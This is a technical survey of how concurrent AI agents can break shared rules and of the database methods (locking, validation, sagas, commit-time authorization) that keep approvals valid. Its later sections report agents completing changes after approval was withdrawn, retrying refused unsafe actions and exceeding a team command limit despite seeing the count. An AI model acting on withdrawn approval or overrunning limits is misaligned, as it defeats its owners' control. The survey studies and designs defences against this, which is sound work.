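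### What other agents are doing at that moment

In the two-backup example, write skew would still occur with a flawless guard that saw agent 2's complete history. The guard would let agent 2 delete y because that history doesn't include agent 1's permission to delete x.

A graph that covers several agents doesn't automatically help. FORGE evaluates an action using only the earlier events that may have influenced it. Agent 1's plan to delete x did not influence agent 2's request, so FORGE doesn't consider the plan when it evaluates the request.

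Existing tests would barely reveal the problem. Zheng and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't fully cover interactions between several agents. Kekatos and colleagues found that their three benchmarks recorded the order of calls within a run, but not real times. That order is enough to check many rules about one agent, but not to tell whether two agents' steps overlapped. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record each event's time and actor, and the state before and after it.

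Running agents in parallel is becoming routine. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives parallel sessions as one reason reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), a user's Claude Code sessions can now find and message one another. An agent could use this to ask whether another session is deleting backups. But the agent has to think to ask, and the answer could be out of date by the time it acts.

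A checker could prevent the loss if it handled both agents' requests one at a time and counted each approved step as already done. After approving the deletion of x, it would treat x as gone and refuse to let agent 2 delete y. It would need only a record of the approvals it had given both agents, not better judgment or a longer history of either one.

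## Can approvals be made to act as if agents ran one at a time?

They can, in principle. Databases have for decades made concurrent transactions behave as if they ran one at a time, and the same methods could be applied to agents. The main obstacle is that an agent's transaction can last minutes, and the classic methods either make other agents wait for it or discard its work when two agents conflict.

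Serializability makes it enough to check each transaction separately. If every transaction keeps the invariant when it runs alone, running them one after another in any order keeps it too, and a serializable history has the same effect as one of those orders, even if nobody knows which. Bailis and colleagues therefore call serializability sufficient for correctness, though not always necessary, since some rules hold without any ordering.

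The argument assumes that each task follows the rules when it runs alone. A task that breaks a rule by itself can also break it when tasks run one at a time, as happened with the leftover reference in the Django refactoring.

### What has to be inside the transaction

The argument fails if every tool call counts as its own transaction, as the two-backups case showed. Looking up the backups, deciding whether another would remain, and deleting y must be a single transaction.

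The unit of work that acts as if it ran alone can be short or long. A short unit contains the checker's lookup, its verdict and the action. This is enough to protect any invariant that the checker tests, and it takes milliseconds if the checker is a program. A long unit also contains the agent's reads and the minutes of reasoning that follow them. An owner needs the long unit when an action is right only because of something the agent read and no written rule covers that dependence. In the canary case, a checker could test a written rule that the canary's image must match the service's. Without that rule, only the long unit includes both the release agent's read of the image and its creation of the canary.

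### One adjudicator for all agents

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* uses the short unit in an architecture called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only the part of the state that its role requires, and it can't change anything. It sends proposals to a "meta-agent", the only component that sees the whole state and may change it. Despite the name, the meta-agent is a fixed checklist and not a language model. It handles each proposal as follows:

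1. It computes the state that the proposed action would produce.
2. It tests that state against every invariant in a fixed order, stopping at the first failure.
3. If all the invariants hold, it commits the new state. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or passes it to a person, depending on the invariant that failed.
4. It logs the decision, along with the failed invariant if there was one.

The meta-agent considers only one proposal at a time. In the paper's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits within the budget on its own, but together they come to $105,000, so the meta-agent refuses whichever proposal it considers second.

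The paper proves that no reachable state breaks an invariant, whatever order proposals arrive in. The theorem assumes nothing about the agents, which may hallucinate or follow an attacker's instructions. The corollary that write skew can't occur follows immediately, because the paper defines write skew by the invalid state it produces.

In the formal model, the agents also take turns reasoning. The system picks an agent, shows it its part of the current state, receives a proposal and decides whether to approve it. But the proof relies only on checking the resulting state, so the agents could reason in parallel and queue only for that check. Some proposals would then rest on outdated information, and the meta-agent would approve them if they broke no written rule. For example, it would approve booking the flight for the wrong week unless a rule tied bookings to the trip date.

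One of the paper's two applications is billing for drug tests under an Arizona health program. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days, but after a relapse the limit is one in seven days. Suppose a patient has a detailed test on March 23. On March 26, a quick test detects opioids and the clinic orders another detailed test. A billing agent with the old abstinence record would predict that the program will pay. The meta-agent also has the new result, so it can apply the stricter limit.

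This scheme is harder to apply when a person makes some of the decisions. The proofs for that version assume that all activity stops while the person decides, so that the decision applies to the current state. That fits the clinic, where everyone waits for the doctor, but it would greatly slow down agents that escalate often. The person may also approve a change that breaks an invariant, so the guarantee holds only if none of their decisions break one.

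### Locks

Two-phase locking can also cover the long unit. A transaction takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same item, but while one holds an exclusive lock, no other transaction can lock the item. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, a transaction holds all its locks until it commits.

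This prevents cycles in the dependency graph. An arrow from T1 to T2 means that they conflict over an item and T1 used it first. T2 could not use the item until T1 committed and released its lock. Every arrow therefore points from an earlier commit to a later one, so no path can return to its starting point.

As an approval procedure, locking freezes whatever an approval relies on until the agent has finished. With the two backups, it works like this:

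1. Both agents take shared locks on x and y and find both backups. The checker approves both deletions.
2. Agent 1 requests an exclusive lock on x and has to wait, because agent 2 still holds a shared lock on it.
3. Agent 2 requests an exclusive lock on y and has to wait for agent 1.
4. Neither can continue, which is called a deadlock. The system aborts agent 2 and releases its locks.
5. Agent 1 deletes x and commits. Agent 2 starts again and finds only y, and the checker refuses to let it delete y.

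The rule still holds, but agent 2 has to repeat its work. To prevent phantoms, a lock must also cover searches. In the canary case, the repair agent's lock on its list of services would stop the release agent from adding a service to it.

Locks are awkward when a person does the checking, because the system holds them while the person thinks. *Aurora DSQL* (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026), an account of Amazon's distributed database, reports that stuck lock-holders frequently cause instability. Several of Amazon's incident reviews involved operators who had gone to lunch while holding locks.

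### Checking again at commit

Optimistic validation lets transactions run without locks. The system records what each transaction reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When the transaction is ready to commit, the system checks whether another transaction has since changed anything it read. If nothing has changed, the system applies the writes; otherwise it discards them and restarts the transaction.

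For agents, this makes every approval provisional. The checker approves both deletions, and agent 1 commits first. Nothing it read has changed, so the system deletes x. When agent 2 tries to commit, the system finds that x has changed since agent 2 read it and aborts the transaction. On its second attempt, agent 2 finds only y, and the checker refuses to let it delete y. Neither agent waited for the other, but agent 2 again did its work twice.

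The private buffer is a problem on live systems. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent repairing a server cluster has to apply a change and observe the effect before it can continue, so its writes can't stay in the buffer until it finishes. Aborting such an agent means reversing changes it has already made, as does aborting an agent to break a deadlock.

Optimistic validation also aborts some transactions unnecessarily. Suppose agent 1 reads a settings file and writes a report about it, while agent 2 edits the file and commits first. Validation aborts agent 1, although letting it commit would give the same result as running agent 1 before agent 2.

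Serializable snapshot isolation lets both of these transactions commit. It relies on the earlier result that every cycle under snapshot isolation contains two antidependencies in a row between concurrent transactions. Cahill, Röhm and Fekete presented the method in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (2008), and Ports and Grittner described PostgreSQL's version in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012). The database tracks antidependencies while transactions run. When a transaction has one coming in and another going out, the database may abort one of the transactions involved without checking for a full cycle, so it still aborts some harmless transactions, though fewer than optimistic validation does.

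In the settings example there is only one antidependency, from agent 1 to agent 2, so the database aborts neither agent. In the backup example each agent has one incoming and one outgoing antidependency, so the database aborts one of them. An approval system could apply the same test, but only if it had a record of everything each agent had read.

### Forcing a conflict on a shared item

An owner can also get protection from a database that provides only snapshot isolation, such as Aurora DSQL. Brooker and colleagues chose this level because transactions read far more often than they write, so aborting only on conflicting writes causes far fewer aborts. To prevent write skew, they advise customers to design their data so that transactions that could together break a rule must write to the same item.

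For the backups, that item could be a record n of how many remain, which every deletion must update:

`r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w1[n] c1 w2[y] w2[n] a2`

Both transactions write n, so the database aborts agent 2 under first-committer-wins. But any two concurrent deletions now conflict, even when there are ten backups and both deletions are harmless. Somebody also has to know the rule in advance and make sure that every deletion updates n.

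An experiment in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) shows why the shared item matters. On a PostgreSQL database, one program tried to delete a stored file that nothing was supposed to refer to, while another program was adding a reference to it. At first, the deletion command itself checked for references, which worked if the reference was already in place when the command started. But when the two operations overlapped, the command deleted the file in all 100 trials, because it worked from a snapshot taken before the other program committed the reference.

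They then made both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else. In all 100 trials, the deletion waited, found the new reference and stopped. The lock raised the median time for an uncontested deletion from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. The lock works only if every program that adds references also takes it.

### What the ordering costs

According to Bailis and colleagues, if transactions take d seconds each and all conflict over the same items, at most 1/d of them can finish per second. The limit is 1,000 per second for database transactions that take one millisecond. It falls to 12 per second when servers in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on each commit, which takes about 83 milliseconds. For agent transactions that last four minutes, the limit is 15 per hour, however many agents there are.

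Optimistic validation is subject to the same limit. Suppose five agents start four-minute tasks together, and each reads something that all the others change. When one agent commits, the other four have to start again. When one of those commits, the remaining three start again, and so on. The five tasks take 20 minutes, the same as running them in turn, but they need 15 runs instead of five.

The bound doesn't apply to agents that use separate data, and it depends on what the transaction includes. If the agent's reasoning happens outside the transaction, and the check and the action together take ten milliseconds, the limit is 100 transactions per second. If a person reads each request while the system holds the locks, d includes the reading time.

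Lyu and colleagues measured these costs on their ten conflicting workloads, each with two agents. The table compares each method with running the agents one after the other. Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, determine most of the price.

| Method | Speed | Tokens | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Only 13% of trials end correctly |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
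| Optimistic validation | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | An agent misjudges a change in 5% of trials |

Locking and optimistic validation, the two classic methods, prevented most of the errors but lost nearly all the benefit of running agents in parallel. Agents tend to read widely when they start, so under locking they soon held shared locks on each other's data and deadlocked when they tried to write. Under optimistic validation, almost any change invalidated something an agent had already read.

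In the canary case, running the agents in turn took 50.2 seconds. With locking, the run took 53.1 seconds. The agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the release agent lost its work and spent about 21 seconds suspended. With optimistic validation, the run took 63.7 seconds. The release agent had begun by listing the whole cluster, so each of the repair agent's three fixes conflicted with that read, and the release agent discarded about 32 seconds of work.

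These comparisons probably make locking look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that conflict, and their locking version takes a shared lock first and upgrades it later, which makes deadlocks more likely. Taking an exclusive lock when an agent first reads anything it might change would avoid many of these deadlocks, but agents would wait for each other more often.

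### Letting agents repair their own plans

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, tells agents about conflicts instead of blocking or aborting the agents. It does so because a language model, unlike an ordinary database program, can often judge whether a change affects its plan and, if so, redo only the affected part.

When the agents start, the software puts them in a fixed order, and the final result should match running them in that order. It applies three rules:

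- **Reads:** An agent's reads include changes by agents ahead of it in the order and leave out changes by agents behind it.
- **Notifications:** If an agent changes something that an agent behind it has already read, the software sends the new value to the agent behind before its next round of reasoning. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs its work if necessary.
- **Late writes:** If an agent writes to an item that an agent behind it has already changed, the software rearranges the writes into the fixed order. This may require undoing the change that came too early, so every tool has to supply a way to reverse its effects. An action that nobody can reverse, such as a payment, waits until all agents ahead have committed.

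Notifications go in only one direction because agents could otherwise keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. Agent 1 must set x to half of y, and agent 2 must set y to half of x. Each reads 8 and writes 4. If each were then notified of the other's change, both would write 2, then 1, and never stop. If agent 1 comes first in the order, only agent 2 is notified that x is now 4. It changes y to 2 and finishes. The result, x = 4 and y = 2, is the same as if agent 1 had finished before agent 2 started.

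In the canary case, the software notified the release agent as soon as the repair agent fixed the image. The release agent read the image again, changed that one setting on the canary and kept the rest of its work. It finished this update 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's fix. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than the uncoordinated run that ended with the wrong image.

CoAgent's guarantee is weaker than locking's, partly because it assumes that agents judge notifications correctly. They failed to do so in 5 of 100 trials. Lyu and colleagues used an inexpensive model and expect better ones to make fewer mistakes, but a 5% failure rate would be too high for a rule about the last backup.

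The guarantee also covers only the state after all agents have finished and handled their notifications. Suppose agent 1 comes before agent 2 in the order, but agent 2 deletes backup y first. Agent 1's reads leave out that deletion, so it finds both backups and deletes x, which leaves no backup. Agent 2 is then notified that x is gone and should restore y, if its deletion tool saved a copy. Registering deletions as irreversible would prevent this temporary loss of both backups, because agent 2 would have to wait for agent 1 to commit before deleting y.

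CoAgent also requires the footprint of every action, which a general command shell doesn't provide. When the working agents ask for tools, a separate agent that can read the target system but not change it builds them with declared footprints. Over 71 maintenance tasks it built 25 tools, and the working agent completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary shell. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the guidance that a list of tools provides, so it is little evidence about concurrency, though it suggests that declared footprints need not make agents less capable.

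### Why another study found much lower costs

Khan tested locking, validation and no coordination on the three workloads described earlier, in 900 sessions with GPT-4o and 900 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o, locking and validation both eliminated stale reads from the edit-review workload, where every uncoordinated session had them. On the triage workload, 33% of uncoordinated sessions had a stale read, compared with 3% under validation and none under locking.

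The remaining 3% came from agents that read shared data without writing any. The validation software followed the default practice of snapshot isolation and rechecked an agent's reads only if the agent also wrote something. In three sessions, the triager read a ticket and sent its decision on without recording it in the shared state, and the reporter then changed the ticket. The software had no write to validate, so it reported no problem. It would likewise not recheck the reads of a supervisor that gives its verdict in a message.

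Validation cost about the same as no coordination, although a more precise comparison of matched sessions showed that it used about 8% more tokens on one workload. Locking added little to the cost on two of the workloads but raised it on triage by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude. Khan calls the validation method "serializable snapshot isolation" in the cost results but writes elsewhere that the pilot did not implement it. The low costs therefore seem to be those of the weaker method that left the 3%.

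Most of the difference from Lyu and colleagues' results comes from how often agents had to repeat work and how much they had to repeat. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, Khan varied the number of conflicts and found that

extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × abort rate

Each abort thus requires roughly one more generation by the model. If 10% of attempts abort, the overhead is about 11%, and if 90% abort, it is about 97%. Lyu and colleagues' workloads, with almost one abort per trial, were near the high end of this range. Their aborts also wasted more time. Optimistic validation discarded half a minute of work in the canary case, whereas Khan's timed sessions with GPT-4o used simulated tools and lasted five to nine seconds.

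The studies also handled conflicts differently. Khan's locking software drops a conflicting operation without retrying it, and in edit-review both methods discarded the reviewer's result in every session. This prevents a review of an outdated document, but the user gets no review. A trial by Lyu and colleagues passed only if both tasks reached a correct result, so their agents had to redo the work. Neither study shows how often agents conflict in ordinary use, which would largely determine how much of an owner's work is dropped or repeated.

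### When changed data does not matter

If a system aborts an agent whenever something it read has changed, many of the aborts will be unnecessary, especially if the agent reads widely. Suppose an agent reads 200 files and each has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of changing during the task. The chance that at least one changes and triggers an abort is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the agent's decision depends on only two of the files.

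Zheng and colleagues measured such false alarms for sixteen kinds of infrastructure work, such as restarting jobs and granting access. For each they created harmful and harmless changes to the data. For example, an agent wants to publish a snapshot of a dataset that has passed its tests. If someone adds a note to the audit record, publishing is still safe, but if a new test fails, it isn't. They compared three guards, each of which makes its check and writes the change in a single database command:

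| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% |
| A condition that the action needs is no longer true | 0% |

None of the guards let an unsafe action through in 3,520 trials each, as long as the danger involved a condition that the test had declared. Zheng and colleagues also tested a checker that read the state and then wrote in a separate command. When they deliberately changed the state between those two steps, the checker let unsafe actions through in 45.5% of trials, the same share as with no check at all.

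The guard that tests conditions uses the short unit. It evaluates the rule when the write happens, so it doesn't matter how old the agent's information is. Its median time was 0.19 milliseconds. A serializable transaction that read, checked and wrote took 0.68 milliseconds and produced no unsafe actions or false alarms. Both delays are negligible next to an agent's reasoning time.

When changes came at random times, the separate check did far better, letting unsafe actions through in at most 0.2% of attempts. In one of these settings, without any check, 66% of attempts were unsafe when the agent acted on information 0.3 seconds old. Most of the danger therefore came from the agent's thinking time rather than the brief gap between the check and the write. A person who takes a minute to approve a request lengthens that gap.

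No single rate describes how often a change invalidates a decision across all agents. Zheng and colleagues set the mix of harmful and harmless changes themselves, so their results can't be used to estimate one. Khan replaced outdated values with current ones in a controlled triage task, and the agent's decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. It usually changed when the two values lay on opposite sides of a boundary between priority levels. In the edit-review sessions described earlier, stale reads changed every reviewer's decision and no editor's, though a changed decision doesn't always mean a broken rule.

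The guards also depend on accurate information. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that relied on the agent to state which version of the record it had read. Some models often stated the wrong version number, and the guard let the action through if the record had since reached that number. This made 4.9% of decisions unsafe overall and 14.7% for the model Phi-4-mini. When the software recorded the version itself, there were no unsafe actions.

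Agents were less likely to retry an unsafe action when the refusal gave them more information. Four small models tried the action again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The share fell to 26.6% with current data, to 5.2% when the message also said that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. The guard would block these attempts anyway, so a clear message mainly saves work.

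Testing only the written conditions misses dangers that nobody included in them. Zheng and colleagues tried five, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the condition guard missed them all. The guard that checks for any change to the record caught three, so although it raises false alarms, it gives some protection against breaking rules that nobody wrote down. An owner could combine the two approaches by refusing an action when a written condition fails and notifying the agent, as CoAgent does, when anything else it has read changes. Neither study tested that combination.

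## What if an approved action cannot be undone?

If an action cannot be undone, the system has to check whether it would break a system-wide rule before it takes effect. If the action can be undone, the system may instead let the agent go ahead and correct mistakes afterward, but any rule the action breaks stays broken until the correction.

### Why a database can abort safely

Both locking and optimistic validation assume the system can discard a transaction's work. As Lyu and colleagues explain, optimistic validation only has to discard the private buffer. Under locking, the transaction changes the real data, but the database can restore the old values. The locks keep other transactions from reading the new values in the meantime. In both cases, nothing else has acted on the discarded work.

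An email, a payment or a change to a live server cluster takes effect as soon as the tool runs. Khan gives the example of a tool that sends an email and then records the confirmation in shared data. Other agents can read the record only after the operation commits, but the recipient gets the email immediately. If the operation is aborted, the record is removed, but the recipient still has the email.

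Gray called effects that nobody can undo "real actions". In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. Many of an agent's actions are less final. For example, a new server setting takes effect at once, but the agent can usually change it back.

Khan's example of the changed trip date can show what the possible responses do. Suppose events happen in this order (the times are invented):

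1. At 0 seconds, an agent reads that the trip starts on 14 June and begins drafting a flight reservation.
2. At 4 seconds, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent.
3. At 8 seconds, the first agent asks to book a flight for 14 June.

The rule requires every booking to match the trip date. If the date in the agent's context is wrong and the checker relies on it, the checker approves the request and the airline books the wrong flight.

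### Staging

Staging means preparing an action but holding back its effect until a final check. It follows from Gray's principle that a system should carry out real actions, which cannot be undone, only after the transaction commits. Gray added that the device should record each action it completes and ignore repeated commands. Otherwise, if a system lost its connection and sent a drilling command again, the device could drill the same hole twice.

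Staging in a database often uses an outbox, a table of unsent messages. The agent's transaction writes "book a flight for 14 June" to the outbox, and another program sends the message only after the transaction commits. In the example, the trip date has changed by the final check at 8 seconds, so the database aborts the transaction and the airline never receives a request.

A small gap remains because a database can't commit its own data and a remote service's action in one atomic step. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) acknowledges this limit of its design. The design resends each message until the remote service confirms it, and relies on the service to ignore duplicates. If the user changed the date after the commit but before the message reached the airline, the airline would still book the wrong flight.

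The agent also needs to know that a staged action hasn't happened yet. In a case described by He and Yu, an agent notes "order placed" before the database confirms the order. If the transaction then aborts, the agent keeps reasoning from a false belief. In their design, the database writes a receipt in the same transaction as the order, and the agent may adopt the belief only once the receipt exists.

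Staging doesn't work when the agent needs the result of an action to continue. For example, an agent can't use a flight's confirmation number to arrange an airport transfer while the booking is still in the outbox. Agents that repair live clusters have the same problem.

Staging is easiest when the work consists of files. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that explores the data, runs code and checks the result in repeated cycles. It adds a cycle's output to the shared workspace only if the check succeeds. Otherwise it discards the output and tries again. The check combines execution errors, measures of the model's confidence and a model's own review, so a wrong result can still pass. The reported 10.6% improvement over other agents on benchmarks measures how well the whole system did its tasks, not how often staging prevented harm.

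CoAgent stages only the actions it can't reverse, making them wait for the agents ahead in its fixed order. This might not save the flight, because the booking would not have to wait for the user's agent if that agent came later in the order.

### Compensation

Compensation lets an action take effect immediately and relies on a later action to offset it. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed it for long transactions, which hold database resources and delay shorter transactions. A saga is a long transaction split into a sequence of shorter ones, with other transactions allowed to run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

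Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the transactions of a saga and C₁, C₂ and so on their compensations. If the saga fails after T₃, the full sequence is

T₁ T₂ T₃ C₃ C₂ C₁

Khan's version for agents uses this reverse order, which matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that created a database and then sent customers' traffic to it must redirect the traffic before deleting the database.

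SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, applies compensation to planning tasks such as booking trips. According to Lyu and colleagues, it has no mechanism to make the work of several agents serializable. A saga also wouldn't cancel the flight on its own, because it compensates when a step fails, and here every step succeeds. The airline accepts the booking, so something else has to detect the wrong date and start the cancellation.

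Compensation also needs information that the original action may destroy. Once an agent has deleted a database, for example, there is nothing left to rebuild it from. Every reversible tool in CoAgent therefore has three parts. The first saves what a reversal would need, such as a copy of the database's structure and contents. The second performs the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. CoAgent deletes the saved material when the agent commits, because it will not undo the action after that. In the maintenance tasks described earlier, all 12 tools that changed the cluster had a working reversal.

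In the flight example, suppose the system detects the mismatch a minute after the booking, cancels the flight and books one for 21 June. If the ticket was fully refundable, the account balance is the same as if the mistake had never happened. But the trip had a flight on the wrong day for that minute, and in that time another agent could have read the booking and reserved a hotel for 14 June, or the last seat on 21 June could have sold. The cancellation is also a new action, which can fail or incur a fee.

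Even a system with perfect checks may need compensation. Suppose the user changes the date the day after the agent books the flight. The booking was correct when the agent made it, so no earlier check could have refused it. To satisfy the rule again, someone has to move the flight or reject the new date.

### When other work depends on a retracted step

If the hotel agent has already relied on the wrong flight, canceling the flight alone leaves a hotel room for the wrong night. Khan calls this a causal cascade: the system retracts one operation but keeps another that was based on it. Let preds(j) be the set of operations whose results operation j used, directly or through other operations. A history contains the failure if there are operations j and p such that

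p ∈ preds(j), the system aborted p, and it did not abort j.

Khan built a runtime (the software that runs the agents and manages their shared data) that records this set for every operation. An operation may commit only if the data it read is still current and none of its predecessors has aborted. When the runtime aborts an operation, it also aborts every operation that depends on it.

In Khan's live test, a planner wrote a one-line plan for an ambiguous support ticket, and an executor read the plan and recorded a result. A supervisor then decided whether to retract the plan. Each agent was a language model, and Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models:

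| Model | Plans retracted | Executor results kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 44.5% | 55.5% |

Supervisors retracted 120 plans. Khan replayed each session with and without the dependency tracking. The executor's result persisted after the retraction in all 120 sessions without the tracking and in none with it.

The perfect score follows from the design. The executor always read the plan, so the runtime always recorded the dependency and removed the result. Khan says this too, and proved that the runtime cannot reach a state that contains the failure. The live runs mainly show that the method works with real models and how much work it discards. The runtime discarded one executor result for every retracted plan, 20% of all results, without checking whether the result might still be correct.

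The runtime also removes only what is in the shared data, so if an executor had emailed the customer, the email would remain. Khan concludes that when effects are irreversible, the system must abort the dependent operations before they act on the outside world. For the hotel agent, this means waiting to pay until the flight is certain, which is another example of staging.

### Checking again at the moment of effect

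An approval can also become invalid because the person who gave it withdraws it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that applies a change checks the approval again as part of the same atomic operation. The change goes through only if all of these conditions hold:

- The approval is still in force and covers this exact action.
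- The facts on which it depended are still true.
- Any earlier steps it required are complete.
- The request has the same target and contents as the approved action.
- Nobody has canceled the task or the branch of work to which it belongs.

A single approval must be both in force and for the current version. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but later withdraws that second approval. If a service checks the two conditions separately, it finds that the first approval is still in force and the second is for the current version, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

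Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about such failures in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In one case, the user approved a command without being shown all of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. One product would run an approved script even if someone had rewritten it since.

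To test how agents respond to such changes, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the approval or a condition changed. The table shows how often the agent completed the change anyway, on a service that didn't check:

| Model | No signal | Agent notified | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
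| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. Without a signal, an agent often had no way to find out about the change. But even when rereading the data would have revealed it, every model went ahead more than half the time. Notifying the agent worked well for the stronger models. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 used it in 34 of 36 runs, and most of the others used it far less often.

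When the service itself made the check, it let through no unauthorized changes and refused no legitimate ones, whichever model was used. This result, too, follows from the design. A more informative finding is that a refusal need not end the task. In a coding test, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production. After 11 of 12 refusals, the three stronger models published to a test server instead. Their instructions allowed this, and they had separate permission for that server.

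Ordinary success scores do not detect when an agent acts on withdrawn approval. In three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the agent's first change. Without protection, four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full credit each time.

He and Yu extend the check to everything the agent relied on. Their example is an agent that orders supplies after reading the inventory, a vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. These are its data, evidence, policy and authority. Their rule, Cognitive Serializability, requires a single moment when all four are unchanged since the agent read them, and the system must keep them unchanged until the database has permanently stored the order. Comparing the certificate file with the earlier copy isn't enough, because the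 issuer may have revoked the certificate without altering the file.

A weaker version accepts changes if the action is still allowed under the new conditions, but it must consider all the changes together. Suppose a flight costs $500, the trip's other bookings cost $200, and the cap is $1,000. If only the other bookings rise, to $450, the $950 total is within the cap. If only the cap falls, to $800, the $700 total is still within it. If both happen, the $950 total exceeds the $800 cap, so the system must refuse.

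When 20% of transactions had changed inputs, He and Yu's prototype committed 80.1% of transactions under the strict version and 92.8% under the weaker one. The 92.8% figure may be unreliable, because the paper's results include an order accepted on the incorrect basis that 60 + 45 is at most 80. The checks added only about 3 milliseconds in this prototype and under 1 millisecond on average in Santos-Grueiro's.

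Commit-time authorization is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a permit for one exact action that works only once and expires after τ seconds. If each clock is accurate to within ε seconds, the action can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the permit was issued. With a five-second permit and clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds, that is 5.2 seconds. An owner who withdraws approval during that time may be too late to stop the action. He and Yu instead require the service that holds the approval to keep it in force until the transaction has finished. The action then cannot happen after approval is withdrawn, but the owner may have to wait to withdraw it, possibly indefinitely if the connection fails and nobody knows the outcome.

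In the flight example, the booking service checks the trip date at 8 seconds, finds 21 June and refuses to make the wrong booking. The agent can then draft a new booking. Since the airline is a separate company, the service would also have to block changes to the date between its check and the airline's answer.

### Temporary and permanent violations

Whether compensation is good enough depends on what can happen while the rule is broken and whether a later action can restore everything the rule protects.

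| Rule | Harm before the repair | Possible repair | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canary uses the same image as its service | None until it receives traffic | Change the image | Any time before the next release |
| Bookings match the trip date | Other agents may rely on the wrong date | Cancel and rebook, if the ticket allows it | Before booking, if the ticket is nonrefundable |
| One backup must survive | A disk failure would destroy the data | Restore a saved copy, if there is one | Before deletion |
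| Somebody holds administrator rights | Nobody can manage the system | None from inside the system | Before removal |
| Secrets stay inside the company | The recipient can read them at once | None | Before sending |

Breaking the rule about administrators can remove the means of repair. Restoring Alice's rights is simple, but only an administrator can do it. A tool that copies a backup before deleting it has in effect kept the backup. The deletion can then be undone, but it frees no disk space until the system erases the copy, which makes the deletion permanent.

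An owner who relies on compensation also accepts a weaker rule, such as "no booking stays wrong for more than ten minutes" instead of "every booking matches the trip date". Refusing steps is not enough to enforce the weaker rule, because it is partly an obligation to act. Something has to find the wrong booking and cancel it in time.

Whether a refund can make up for an overspend depends on why the spending limit exists. If the limit keeps a department within its monthly budget, a refund an hour later may be enough. But if it keeps enough money in an account to pay salaries, an overspend at noon can make payroll fail at one o'clock, even if the refund arrives at two.

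## Can a shared limit be divided so that each agent checks only its own share?

An owner can divide a limit this way if it applies to a total, such as dollars spent or commands run. Each agent gets a share in advance and checks only that share, however many other agents are using theirs at the same time. But shares can go unused, agents can crash while holding them, and many harms don't add up the way dollars do.

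*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* gives an example in which two agents share a $100,000 budget. Agent A's $45,000 purchase and agent B's $60,000 purchase each fit the budget, but together they exceed it.

Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence* that when two or more agents share any budget of at least one unit, two of them can each make a purchase that is valid from the same starting state, yet together exceed the budget. For example, both agents might spend 6 from a budget of 10. In database terms, the purchases are not invariant-confluent, a property that the next section covers. More checks don't help if each covers only one agent's spending, because none of them tests the total. The owner can either use one ledger to check the total at every purchase or divide the budget in advance.

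### Why showing agents the total is not enough

Heng tried both remedies on TeamBench, a benchmark for teams made up of a planner, an executor and a verifier. In one task the whole team could run at most 20 commands. Each version of the team ran five times with the same model, GPT-6 Sol:

| Version | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| No control | 5 of 5 |
| The agents can see the live count | 4 of 5 |
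| The software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| The executor may run 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

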